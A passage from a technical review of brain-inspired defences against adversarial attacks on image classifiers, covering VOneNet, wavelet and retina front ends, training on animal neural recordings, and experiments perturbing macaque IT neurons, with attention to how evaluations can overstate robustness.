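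FGSM and PGD were the only attacks tested, and there was no adversarially trained network for comparison. The networks are also weak classifiers, with accuracy of 94.2% at best on clean MNIST digits and 34% on CIFAR-10 under the constraint on weights. These limitations do not show that the robustness is false. But Inoue and colleagues describe saturation in the manner of Nayebi and Ganguli as a superior, state-of-the-art defence, and do not cite the comment that showed nine years earlier that this defence fails.

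### Low sensitivity and unreadable gradients

Two properties of a network can make a gradient attack fail. The output may change very little anywhere within the perturbation budget, in which case no attack can succeed. Or the output may change a lot, but in jumps or through slopes so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient at a single point cannot distinguish these cases because it describes only the immediate surroundings of that point.

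For a linear classifier the true sensitivity is easy to calculate. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, used this to study a sparse front end. A matrix $W$ reduces the image $x$ to at most 200 numbers, and a classifier with weights $u$ chooses between two classes according to the sign of $u^\top W x + b$. Let $m(x)$ be the margin, the distance of this score from zero on the correct side. A perturbation of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel can move the score by $\varepsilon \|W^\top u\|_1$ and no further, so the answer is safe against every attack with a budget below

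$$\varepsilon^\star(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_1}$$

The cat-and-dog classifier had a margin of 5, and the absolute values of its weights added up to 1,000. Its safe budget was therefore 5/1,000 = 0.005, so an attack of 0.01 was bound to succeed.

Sparsity helps by shrinking the denominator. Steunou and colleagues compared principal component analysis, in which each output depends on every pixel, with a sparse variant that keeps about 5% of the weights. Each row of $W$ has length 1 in both. If a row's weight is spread evenly over 784 pixels, its absolute weights add up to $\sqrt{784} = 28$, whereas with 39 non-zero weights the sum cannot exceed $\sqrt{39} \approx 6.2$. Where $W$ has a zero, the pixel has no effect on that output whatever its value, whereas a zero gradient in a saturated network can hide a jump that a better attack could find.

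Nayebi and Ganguli had made nearly the same argument in a part of their paper that the dispute over gradients did not affect. Their saturated networks had many weights near zero and a few very large ones, as the brain does. They showed that, in a linear classifier that compares two patterns, such weights can increase the perturbation an attacker needs, relative to the strength of the image, by as much as 300% compared with the weights of an ordinary network. This is a true reduction in sensitivity, but it was not nearly enough by itself. The networks that Brendel and Bethge trained had a similar pattern of weights, and one FGSM step with a usable gradient still defeated them.

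Counting zeros in the gradient does not show whether robustness is real either. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) attributes the robustness of spiking networks to input gradients that are mostly zero, which make attacks harder to optimise. The robustness is real if the zero entries belong to pixels that do not matter anywhere within the perturbation budget. But if some of those pixels start to matter once a neuron has switched, an attack that averages gradients over a neighbourhood may well find them.

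Where no exact calculation is available, the evidence has to come from attacks that do not depend on the local gradient. Steunou and colleagues put a small ReLU network behind each front end and tested both versions with gradient attacks and with the gradient-free Square Attack. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the sparse version kept an accuracy above 95% under FGSM, while the dense one fell below 80%. Under Square Attack, the sparse version had only a slight advantage at telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. The exact guarantee holds only for linear classifiers, so it does not cover these networks. A looser bound does, which multiplies the sensitivity of the front end by that of the network behind it, but a sparse front end reduces only the first factor.

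## VOneNet: a model of the primary visual cortex as the first layer

VOneNet takes many of its design details from measurements of the brain, whereas most brain-inspired defences borrow one idea from neuroscience, such as competition between neurons, and leave the details to the designer. Its first layer is a fixed model of V1, the primary visual cortex. The layer's filters follow statistics recorded in monkeys, and their outputs are as noisy as those of real neurons. An ordinary image classifier then processes the layer's output. On ImageNet, VOneNet nearly matched adversarial training, but only against perturbations of one colour step or less. It did far worse at the perturbation size usually used for small images, and most of its resistance to attackers depended on the noise.

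### Networks that resemble V1 are harder to fool

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, first measured how well the internal activity of each of 30 existing networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 images of textures and noise. They then attacked the networks with very weak PGD. Networks that better predicted the neurons' responses kept more accuracy under attack (r = 0.85).

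Three of the 30 networks had gone through adversarial training. They predicted the V1 neurons better than any of the others, and the attacks hardly affected them. Without these three networks, the correlation is 0.73, so the fit to V1 accounts for about half of the variation in robustness among the remaining 27.

Resembling V1 may make a network robust, or some other property, such as a reliance on coarse patterns in the image, may produce both. Dapello and colleagues tested the first possibility by building a model of V1 into a network and checking whether the network became harder to fool.

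### From pixels to noisy responses

A VOneNet is an existing classifier, usually ResNet50, with its first block of layers replaced by the V1 model. The V1 model's weights are fixed. A small trained layer after it reduces its 512 channels to the number that the rest of the network takes as input.

The image first passes through a bank of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

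$$g(u, v) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2} - \frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f u + \varphi)$$

Here $u$ runs across the stripes and $v$ along them. The spatial frequency $f$ sets how fine the stripes are, $\varphi$ shifts them sideways, and the two $\sigma$ values set the patch's size and shape. The output is large where the image has an edge or stripe of matching width and orientation, and many V1 neurons respond similarly. Dapello and colleagues drew the values for each channel at random from distributions measured in monkeys. The resulting filters are more varied than those an ordinary network learns in its first layer. Each filter takes input from only one of the three colour channels.

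Half of the channels then behave like simple cells, which set negative outputs to zero, as a ReLU does. The other half behave like complex cells, which combine the squared outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If a striped pattern slides sideways, one output follows a cosine and the other a sine, and because $\cos^2 + \sin^2 = 1$ the combined response stays the same. A complex cell therefore detects stripes of a certain width and orientation regardless of their exact position in its patch.

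The last step adds noise. When a monkey sees the same picture twice, a V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes each time, and the variance of that number is about equal to its mean. The model rescales its outputs to match real neurons, which fired 0.324 spikes on average in a window of 25 milliseconds. It then adds Gaussian noise with a variance equal to the activation:

$$r_i = z_i + \sqrt{z_i}\;\xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

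At the average activation of 0.324, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.324} \approx 0.57$, which is larger than the signal. The noise stays on during both training and use.

Noise of this size swamps any small change to a single unit. But the front end has about 1.6 million units (512 channels at 56 × 56 positions), and a coordinated perturbation adds up across them while independent noise largely cancels, as in the cat-and-dog classifier. The noise probably helps mainly by changing what the later layers learn. It makes weights that depend on fine differences between a few units useless in training, so the network has to pool many units and rely on larger patterns.

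### Results on ImageNet

The table compares VOneResNet50 with the plain network and two defences based on training. One is adversarial training at 4/255. The other, meant for common corruptions, trains on images with specially chosen noise and images with altered textures. The white-box column averages accuracy under PGD attacks in three norms ($\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$, which sums the absolute changes), with two budgets for each. The corruption column averages accuracy over 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths.

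| Model | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| Noise and altered textures | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| VOneResNet50 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

VOneResNet50 has the best average across the three columns, 5.3 points ahead of adversarial training, although it does not lead in any single column. It gained 34.7 points over the plain network against adversarial attacks, but only 1.2 points on common corruptions. Training it also takes much less computation than adversarial training because it needs no adversarial examples.

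The attacks were very weak, however, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of one colour step, so saving the attacked picture as an ordinary 8-bit image file would round the perturbation away. Dapello and colleagues had originally chosen budgets this small because stronger attacks defeat all standard networks and leave no differences to study. The choice is less suitable for a comparison with adversarial training, because the adversarially trained network had lost 13 points of clean accuracy by being trained to withstand 4/255, and the test never went above a quarter of that budget. Dapello and colleagues write that adversarial training is still the strongest defence against the kind of attack used in training.

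Within those budgets, they attacked their own model more thoroughly than most designers of brain-inspired defences did at the time. They wrote the noise in the form shown above, with a random draw $\xi_i$ that does not depend on the image, so the gradient passes through the noise layer intact. They averaged ten gradient samples at every PGD step. They also checked that more steps made the attack stronger and that accuracy fell to 0% once the budget was large enough, so two of the usual symptoms of gradient masking were absent.

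### How much comes from the noise

They then removed or changed one part of the front end at a time and retrained the network. The figures are changes in percentage points relative to the complete VOneResNet50.

| Change to the front end | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter values drawn uniformly, ignoring the measured distributions | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No filters for fine detail | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
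| No filters for coarse detail | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Without noise, accuracy under attack drops to 20.5%, only about four points above the plain ResNet50, so the filters and cell types alone provide roughly an eighth of the gain against attackers. Dapello and colleagues also found that adding the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50 gave less than half of VOneResNet50's total improvement on attacks and corruptions combined. They could not explain why noise protects the network much better when it comes after V1-like filters.

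Using the measured distributions made no detectable difference to robustness to attack, since the gain of 0.4 points from ignoring them is within the margin of error. The noise-free version also predicts the V1 recordings about as well as the complete model, but is far less robust. This counts against the simple interpretation of the original correlation, that a better fit to V1 makes a network robust.

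Defences that rely on randomness often score well because the attacker's gradients are noisy, and averaging ten samples reduces that noise only by a factor of about three. Dapello and colleagues therefore ran a test with the noise switched off after training, for both the attack and classification, which gives the attacker exact gradients. The model kept more than half of its gain in robustness. This is good evidence that training with noise made the later layers less sensitive, at least to perturbations this small.

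Those layers do not seem to resemble the ones that adversarial training produces. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, fed videos to a range of networks and measured how sharply the path of each network's activity bends. If $x_t$ is the activity for frame $t$, the curvature is the angle between successive steps $x_t - x_{t-1}$ and $x_{t+1} - x_t$. Earlier experiments had found that human perception straightens natural videos, and adversarially trained object classifiers did too. In a VOneNet, the path became straighter up to the V1 stage, then bent sharply at the noise layer and stayed more curved than the path of the raw pixels.

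The jump in curvature at the noise layer is expected, because independent noise in each frame turns a path into a zigzag, and pure noise would give an average angle of about 120 degrees. A more informative result is that curvature still rose after the V1 stage, although by less, when Harrington and colleagues set the noise to zero. Training with noise therefore doesn't teach the later layers to represent moving images along the straighter paths found in people and in adversarially trained networks.

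### The same design at the usual budget

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the V1 front end before a small three-layer network and tested it on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. That budget is 8 times the larger and 32 times the smaller of the two $\ell_\infty$ budgets used on ImageNet. They ran PGD for 20 steps and, like Dapello and colleagues, averaged ten gradient samples at each step. They also tried other front ends and other kinds of noise.

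| First layer | Noise | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model | Like neurons | 58.66% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| V1 model | None | 64.42% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Random fixed filters | Like neurons | 68.26% | 0.07% | 11.26% |
| Wavelet transform | Constant, 0.1 | 56.27% | 20.74% | 39.75% |
| Wavelet transform | Constant, 0.2 | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Wavelet transform | None | 76.44% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
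| Ordinary, with adversarial training | None | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

The V1 model kept 9.47% accuracy under PGD, while an adversarially trained network with almost the same clean accuracy kept 31.49%. Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, but scoring near that level doesn't mean the model has no robustness, because attacks at this budget push most undefended networks well below it. The V1 model nearly matched adversarial training on ImageNet, but here it trails by 22 points.

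Su and Kempe attribute the difference to the weaker attacks in the original work. This is probably the main reason, though they changed more than the attack budget. The front end was designed for images 224 pixels wide, but they used its default settings on CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide. Other researchers adjusted its field of view and filter spacing before using it on small images. The network behind it was also tiny, and even with adversarial training it is far weaker than the networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. A better adapted VOneNet might do somewhat better, but it would have to more than triple its score to catch up.

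The ablation results agree with those on ImageNet. V1 filters without noise gave no useful protection against PGD, and neither did noise added after random filters.

### Why the higher AutoAttack score does not count

AutoAttack gives the opposite ranking, with the V1 model scoring 27.57% and the adversarially trained network 26.18%. Someone who looked only at this standard benchmark would conclude that the V1 model is more robust.

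But PGD had already found perturbations that fooled the V1 model on about 90% of the images, and those perturbations still work even if another attack finds fewer. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so the score to use is the lowest from any valid attack, which is 9.47% for the V1 model and 26.18% for the adversarially trained network.

AutoAttack is normally the harsher test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, used FGSM and PGD for its main tests because AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. In Su and Kempe's table, too, AutoAttack is at least as strong as PGD on every model without noise. But it is weaker than PGD on every model with noise, often by 10 points or more, which suggests that the noise weakens AutoAttack.

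Su and Kempe used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages gradients, but averaging does not help where the attack's next step depends on comparing two noisy scores. An attack can also keep an image that the model misclassified only because of one draw of the noise and classifies correctly on the next run. Plain PGD uses a fixed step size and makes no such comparisons, so it can fail in fewer ways.

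AutoAttack cannot verify that these models are genuinely robust, although Su and Kempe use it for that purpose. A stronger test would average many more gradient samples per step, then classify each attacked image many times to measure how often the model is correct.

### A wavelet transform with plain noise

Su and Kempe's main result is that a front end with no monkey data in it did better. They replaced the V1 model with a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed operation from signal processing. A wavelet is a short wave pattern with a certain width and direction. The transform filters the image $x$ with many wavelets $\psi$, takes the magnitude of each response, and averages it over a neighbourhood with a smoothing filter $\phi$. Averaging loses detail, so the transform recovers some of it by filtering the magnitudes with a second set of wavelets before averaging:

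$$S_1 = |x * \psi_1| * \phi, \qquad S_2 = \big|\,|x * \psi_1| * \psi_2\,\big| * \phi$$

The $*$ stands for convolution, which slides the filter across the image. After the transform, they added Gaussian noise of the same strength everywhere and tuned only that strength.

With a noise level of 0.1, clean accuracy was 56.27%, close to that of the V1 model, and accuracy under PGD was 20.74%, more than twice that of the V1 model. More noise raised accuracy under PGD to 24.84% but reduced clean accuracy to 46.12%. Without noise, the transform had the highest clean accuracy in the table (76.44%) but no robustness. Noise is again needed for robustness, and it lowers clean accuracy by 20 to 30 points. Adversarial training still beats every version under PGD. The wavelet figures may also be too high, since they depend on the same ten gradient samples, whereas the adversarially trained network has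 exact gradients.

The two front ends are more similar than the title suggests. The wavelets in a scattering transform look much like Gabor filters, and taking the magnitude of a response is nearly what a complex cell does. The transform leaves out the measured distributions, the simple cells and the neuron-like form of the noise. It also adds heavy averaging, so it turns an image into about 15,500 numbers, compared with about 524,000 for the V1 model. This coarser description may well explain its advantage. Either way, matching the measurements from monkeys is not necessary for this degree of robustness, which fits the earlier finding that VOneNet was no less robust to attacks when its designers ignored the measured distributions.

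One of Su and Kempe's other conclusions is less secure. The V1 model needed neuron-like noise, and constant noise gave it no robustness against PGD, so they describe the biological form of the noise as seemingly indispensable there. But the amounts differed greatly. In their version the noise on a unit with output $z$ has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{|0.35z + 0.07|}}{0.35}$$

The standard deviation of VOneNet's noise is 0.76 for a silent unit and 1.85 for a unit with an output of 1. The strongest constant noise tested was 0.35, so the V1 model may simply have needed more noise, whatever its form.

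### Where the measured tuning does help

The measurements from monkeys do matter for images that have not been attacked. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) built two versions of the V1 front end for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 pictures in 200 classes. They sampled the filters for one from the measured distributions and for the other uniformly from the same ranges. They removed the noise from both and tested them on the 15 common corruptions.

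Average accuracy on corrupted images was about 23.9% with the measured distributions, 21.8% with uniform ones and 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet18, so V1-like filters in the wrong proportions gave no benefit. The version with measured distributions beat the uniform one on every type of corruption and was slightly better on clean images.

To find out why, Barbulescu and colleagues estimated how much each group of filters influences the next layers by multiplying the number of filters in the group, their average activity and the average size of the weights they feed into. Filters for very fine stripes dominated the uniform version. In the other version, filters for somewhat coarser stripes had more influence, and noise and blur presumably damage those stripes less. The "robustness" in their title refers only to corruptions. They ran no adversarial attacks, and there is little reason to expect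 either version to resist them well without the noise layer.

### Adding the retina and the thalamus

Visual signals pass through the retina and then the thalamus before they reach V1, and VOneNet leaves both out. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) adds them as another fixed stage. RetinaNets have only this stage in front of an ordinary classifier, while EVNets (early vision networks) have this stage followed by the V1 model.

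The new stage first adapts to the light. It subtracts the local average brightness $\bar{x}$ from each pixel value $x$ and divides by it, giving $(x - \bar{x})/\bar{x}$. If the lighting doubles, $x$ and $\bar{x}$ both double and the result stays the same. Next come centre-surround filters, which compare a small spot with its surroundings:

$$w(x, y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2 + y^2}{r_c^2}\right) - k\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2 + y^2}{r_s^2}\right)$$

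In this formula, $x$ and $y$ are positions, $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and the surround, and $k$ sets the strength of the surround. Three of the four channels compare colours, such as red in the centre with green around it. The fourth ignores colour, and the model divides this channel's output by the local contrast plus a constant of 0.3, which makes the responses to faint and strong patterns more similar.

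Again on Tiny ImageNet and without noise, using both stages helped more than using either alone. Average accuracy on corrupted images was about 22.0% for ResNet18, 24.3% with the V1 model, 24.7% with the retina stage and 26.0% with both. Clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 55.7%. Piper and colleagues did not test attacks in that work.

The formulas suggest why gains on corruptions need not carry over to adversarial attacks. The designer builds a stage that cancels particular changes, such as dimmer light or lower contrast, but an attacker can pick any other change within the budget. Dividing by contrast might even help the attacker. In a flat area such as clear sky, the divisor is close to 0.3, so the stage amplifies a small perturbation by a factor of about three. The same perturbation keeps its original size in an area with a local contrast of 0.7.

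Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) tested a later version against attacks as well, in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. They moved to full-size ImageNet with ResNet50 and restored the noise, now in both stages. An automatic search tuned the new stage until its responses matched six properties of real neurons in the thalamus, such as the size of the area they respond to. The attack was PGD with 64 steps, and the $\ell_\infty$ budgets now ranged from 1/1020 to 16/255, a large improvement on the original test.

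The resulting EVNet beat the plain ResNet50 by 9.3% on a combined robustness score. This score averages accuracy over attacks, common corruptions and changes of style such as sketches and cartoons, so it can rise even if one of them doesn't improve. It also mixes strong attacks with ones too small to represent in an 8-bit image. The researchers tested what parts of the front end contributed by removing them, but used only the two weakest attack budgets for each norm. The most practical result is that adding the front end to a network trained with PRIME, a method that distorts training images in many ways, raised the combined score by a further 6.2%, so the front end improves robustness beyond what varied training images provide.

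### Contrast and retina filters in 2025 and 2026

Some recent front ends copy only the early stages of vision. Others, such as the one in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), imitate how the eye moves and sees sharply only where it is looking.

Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, keep only the contrast step. They blur the image repeatedly to produce five successively blurrier copies, then subtract the average of these copies from the original. This leaves uniform areas near zero and makes edges stand out. They trained networks on daytime street scenes to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on, then tested them at night and in bad weather. The filter left daytime accuracy about the same and improved results at night.

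In other conditions the benefit depends on the network. Across all the adverse conditions in one dataset, the best variant of the filter raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 23.6% to 34.6% for DeepLabv3+, an older network. For InternImage, the strongest network, the overlap fell from 72.0% to 68.4%, and it was lower with the filter in fog, rain and snow alike. Stracke and colleagues describe the filter as a general aid to robustness, but judging by their figures, it seems to help mostly networks that already cope badly with such conditions. The tests also covered conditions such as darkness and fog, not adversarial attacks, so they don't show whether the filter defends against attacks.

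Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, do claim a defence against attackers. Gap junctions are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells. The model treats each pixel of a greyscale CIFAR-10 image as a light-sensitive cell with voltage $V_i$:

$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L(V_i - E_L) + \sum_j g_{\text{gap}}(V_j - V_i) + I_i$$

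The current $I_i$ comes from the pixel's brightness, the first term on the right represents charge leaking away, and the sum represents current flowing between neighbours until their voltages even out. The filter is in effect an elaborate kind of smoothing. After 300 simulated milliseconds, it passes each cell's peak voltage to an ordinary classifier.

Under PGD with a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, three classifiers with this filter kept between 44% and 68% accuracy. Adding random black and white dots to the training images raised this to between 69% and 85%, which would put the best classifier well above any entry on RobustBench. But Yue and colleagues computed the perturbations without passing the gradient through the filter and applied the filter afterwards, so the attack targeted a different system from the one they tested. For two of the three classifiers trained with dots, one-step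 FGSM also reduced accuracy more than 30-step PGD did, despite having half the budget, which is a classic warning sign of an unreliable evaluation.

They then rewrote the filter as a network of 600 layers, one for each time step, so that gradients could pass through it. FGSM and PGD now succeeded, and the gain in robustness disappeared. Yue and colleagues conclude that gap junctions probably mask the true gradient. They defend the original setup on biological grounds, since the brain has no pathway that sends error signals from the cortex back to the retina. This may be a reason not to train the filter, but an attacker works from a copy of the model and can still compute gradients through it.

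## Networks trained to match recordings from animal brains

VOneNet's designers had to choose which properties of V1 to build in, and at least one of these, the measured distribution of filters, made no difference to how well the network resisted attacks. Training a network on brain recordings avoids this choice. Researchers record how an animal's neurons respond to thousands of pictures, then train a network to classify images and match those responses at the same time. The network might pick up whatever makes the animal's vision robust, even if nobody knows what that is. But matching mouse neurons made a network only slightly harder to attack, and an experiment on a monkey suggests that single neurons are no more robust than the units of an adversarially trained network.

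### The second loss term

The method adds a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{neural}}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is large when the network's internal activity differs from the recordings, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Training uses no adversarial examples.

One version of the neural term measures the error in predicting each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the features in one of the network's layers. Another compares similarities between pictures, so that two pictures that produce similar patterns of activity in the animal should also do so in the network. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, argue that similarities are the tighter constraint, because a weighted sum can compensate for many differences between the network's features and the neurons. For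 instance, it can amplify faint features, so a network could predict the neurons from a small part of its activity and still classify with features that the neurons lack.

Because neural responses are noisy, researchers first train a separate model to predict them, then train the classifier to match those predictions instead of the raw recordings.

### Mouse V1

Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, for half a second each, and recorded from about 8,000 neurons in V1 at a time. For each picture $i$ they collected the responses in a vector $r_i$, giving reliable neurons more weight, and measured the similarity of two pictures as the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

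$$S_{ij} = \frac{(r_i - \bar r)\cdot(r_j - \bar r)}{\|r_i - \bar r\|\,\|r_j - \bar r\|}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average response to all the pictures. The mice saw 100 of the pictures ten times, which allowed a check on the noise. Similarities from single viewings correlated at only 0.39 with the averages over repeats, while those from the predictive model correlated at 0.73.

The neural loss for a pair of pictures was

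$$L_{\text{neural}} = \big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{network}}_{ij}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{mouse}}_{ij})\big]^2$$

The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so the gap between similarities of 0.90 and 0.95 becomes about seven times as wide as the gap between 0 and 0.05. Li and colleagues gave five candidate layers trainable weights to determine which should resemble V1, and training usually settled on a single early layer. The classifier was a ResNet18 for greyscale CIFAR-10 images, and the extra term roughly doubled the training time.

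They searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer on each of 1,000 test images, instead of fixing a budget, and reported the median size. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, they used PGD with a range of step sizes and up to 200 steps. For $\ell_2$, they used an attack that follows the boundary between right and wrong answers. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network trained to match | Median perturbation, $\ell_\infty$ | Median perturbation, $\ell_2$ |
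|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| A layer of another network (VGG19) | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities, shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse data raised the median $\ell_\infty$ perturbation needed to fool the network by 36%, but from a very low starting point. An attacker can still fool the network on more than half of the images without changing any pixel by a full colour step (1/255, or 0.0039). Li and colleagues report a median of 0.029 for an adversarially trained network, more than eight times the median with the mouse data.

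Shuffling assigns the similarities to the wrong pairs of pictures, so the targets no longer contain any information about how a mouse sees the pictures. Shuffled targets still produced more than half of the $\ell_\infty$ gain and half of the $\ell_2$ gain, so part of the benefit comes from giving the network any second task of this kind. The remaining gain, which can be attributed to the mouse data, is 0.0004, or a tenth of a colour step.

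Gradient masking probably does not explain the gain. The researchers included Brendel and Bethge, who had exposed the masking in saturated networks, and they tuned the attacks separately for each network. In a later round with more attacks, those that change only a few pixels worked equally well on all the networks. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence against masking. The gain also appeared under both norms.

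The effect was much larger with random noise. At the highest noise level, the network trained on mouse data kept about 50% accuracy and the ordinary one about 20%. Training on the raw recordings, without the predictive model, did not give the same improvement.

### Macaque V1 and IT

Mice see less sharply than primates, so monkeys may be a better model for object recognition. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, recorded from 458 V1 neurons in two macaques that looked at about 24,000 greyscale ImageNet pictures for 120 milliseconds each. They trained a VGG-19 network to classify Tiny ImageNet pictures and to predict the neurons' responses from one of its middle layers. The loss learns its own balance between the two tasks:

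$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2} L_{\text{class}} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2} L_{\text{neural}} + \log \sigma_c + \log \sigma_n$$

Training adjusts $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_n$ along with the network's weights. A larger $\sigma_n$ makes errors on the neurons count for less, but it also increases the logarithm term in the loss, which keeps training from raising $\sigma_n$ until the neurons have no effect.

They first checked whether this kind of training can transfer robustness. They trained a network on distorted pictures, used its lower layers to simulate neural responses, and trained a second network to match those responses on clean pictures only. In most cases, the second network became nearly as robust to the distortions as the first. Responses to clean pictures can therefore carry information about how to handle distorted ones.

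To test networks trained on monkey responses, Safarani and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on each of 14 common corruptions by that of an ordinary network and averaged the ratios. Training on predicted responses gave a score of 118%, raw responses 109%, and shuffled responses 98%. The gains came on noise, blur and digital distortions such as compression, but not on weather effects. Accuracy on clean images fell from 49.3% to 46.3%. Networks that predicted V1 better tended to be more robust, and this relation almost vanished when the responses were shuffled.

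The shuffled control is more convincing here than in the mouse experiment, because shuffled responses gave no benefit. But Safarani and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks. Their network seems to have learned to give less weight to noise and more to the edges of the main object, which could help with corruptions and still leave the network vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Both teams proposed moving on to later visual areas, and Dapello and colleagues, the designers of VOneNet, did so with macaque IT. They trained a network on a similarity measure close to the one Li and colleagues used, and checked it on separate monkey recordings. According to MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain*, the training made the model more robust. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, say it improved both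 adversarial robustness and agreement with human behaviour. This is the most direct support for copying a late stage of vision. The mouse results show that judging this evidence also requires comparing the gain with those from adversarial training and from training on shuffled recordings.

### Attacking neurons in a monkey

All of this work assumes that the neurons are robust. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested the assumption by attacking them. They recorded from 21 sites in the IT cortex of a macaque, each picking up the activity of a few neurons, and searched for small changes to a picture that would alter a site's firing as much as possible. They defined the sensitivity of site $i$ as

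$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the site's response to picture $x$ and $\sigma_i$ is how much its response normally varies from one clean picture to another. A sensitivity of 1 means that the perturbation moves the response by as much as a typical change of picture does. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ puts neurons, measured in spikes per second, on the same scale as artificial units.

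Nobody can compute gradients through a monkey, so Guo and colleagues attacked a substitute:

1. They built a model of the 21 sites from an adversarially trained ResNet50.
2. They ran PGD against the model, separately for each site, to raise or lower its predicted response.
3. They showed the clean and perturbed pictures to the monkey for a tenth of a second each and recorded the real responses.
4. They retrained the model on these responses and started again the next day with new pictures.

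The experiment lasted six days. With perturbations limited to $\varepsilon = 1$, the effect on the real neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last. Random noise of the same size had far less effect, which helps explain why earlier experiments missed this sensitivity.

In an ordinary ResNet50, perturbations moved units in the last layer before the class scores by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, in line with the common view that biological vision is more robust. However, units in the same layer of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

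The true gap may be wider, because the figure for the monkey is a lower bound. The measure is defined by the worst perturbation within the budget, but the attack found only the worst one for an imperfect model of the neurons. An attack using a better model could find a more damaging perturbation. Guo and colleagues had exact gradients for the networks and took the best of 100 attacks of 250 steps each.

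To avoid counting noise as an effect, they also used the previous day's model to predict whether each perturbation would raise or lower the response, and counted a change in the wrong direction as negative. Random variation then averages out, and wrong predictions reduce the estimate. Averaging absolute differences would make any neuron look sensitive, because a neuron might fire 8 times on one viewing of a picture and 12 times on the next viewing of the same picture.

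IT neurons often respond more to some kinds of object than to others, but the perturbations could also override these preferences. With an average budget of 4, a perturbed picture from a site's least preferred category produced as strong a response as pictures from its most preferred one. At a budget of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category. The perturbed pictures mostly did not look like that category.

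### From single neurons to perception

Guo and colleagues found it paradoxical that monkeys and people seem to see robustly even though the neurons they rely on are easy to disturb. In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that the paradox arises only if a few neurons encode each category. If the brain reads the category from a large population of neurons, the system can be robust even though its individual neurons are not.

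If a later brain area averaged the responses of 1,000 neurons to decide whether a picture shows a dog, an attack that swung one neuron from its lowest to its highest response would move the average by only a thousandth of its range. To change the decision, a single perturbation would have to push hundreds of neurons towards the wrong answer at once, but Guo and colleagues designed a separate perturbation for each site. Stable neurons would not guarantee robustness either. Slight shifts towards the wrong answer in all 1,000 could together change the decision, just as many tiny pixel changes did in the cat-and-dog classifier.

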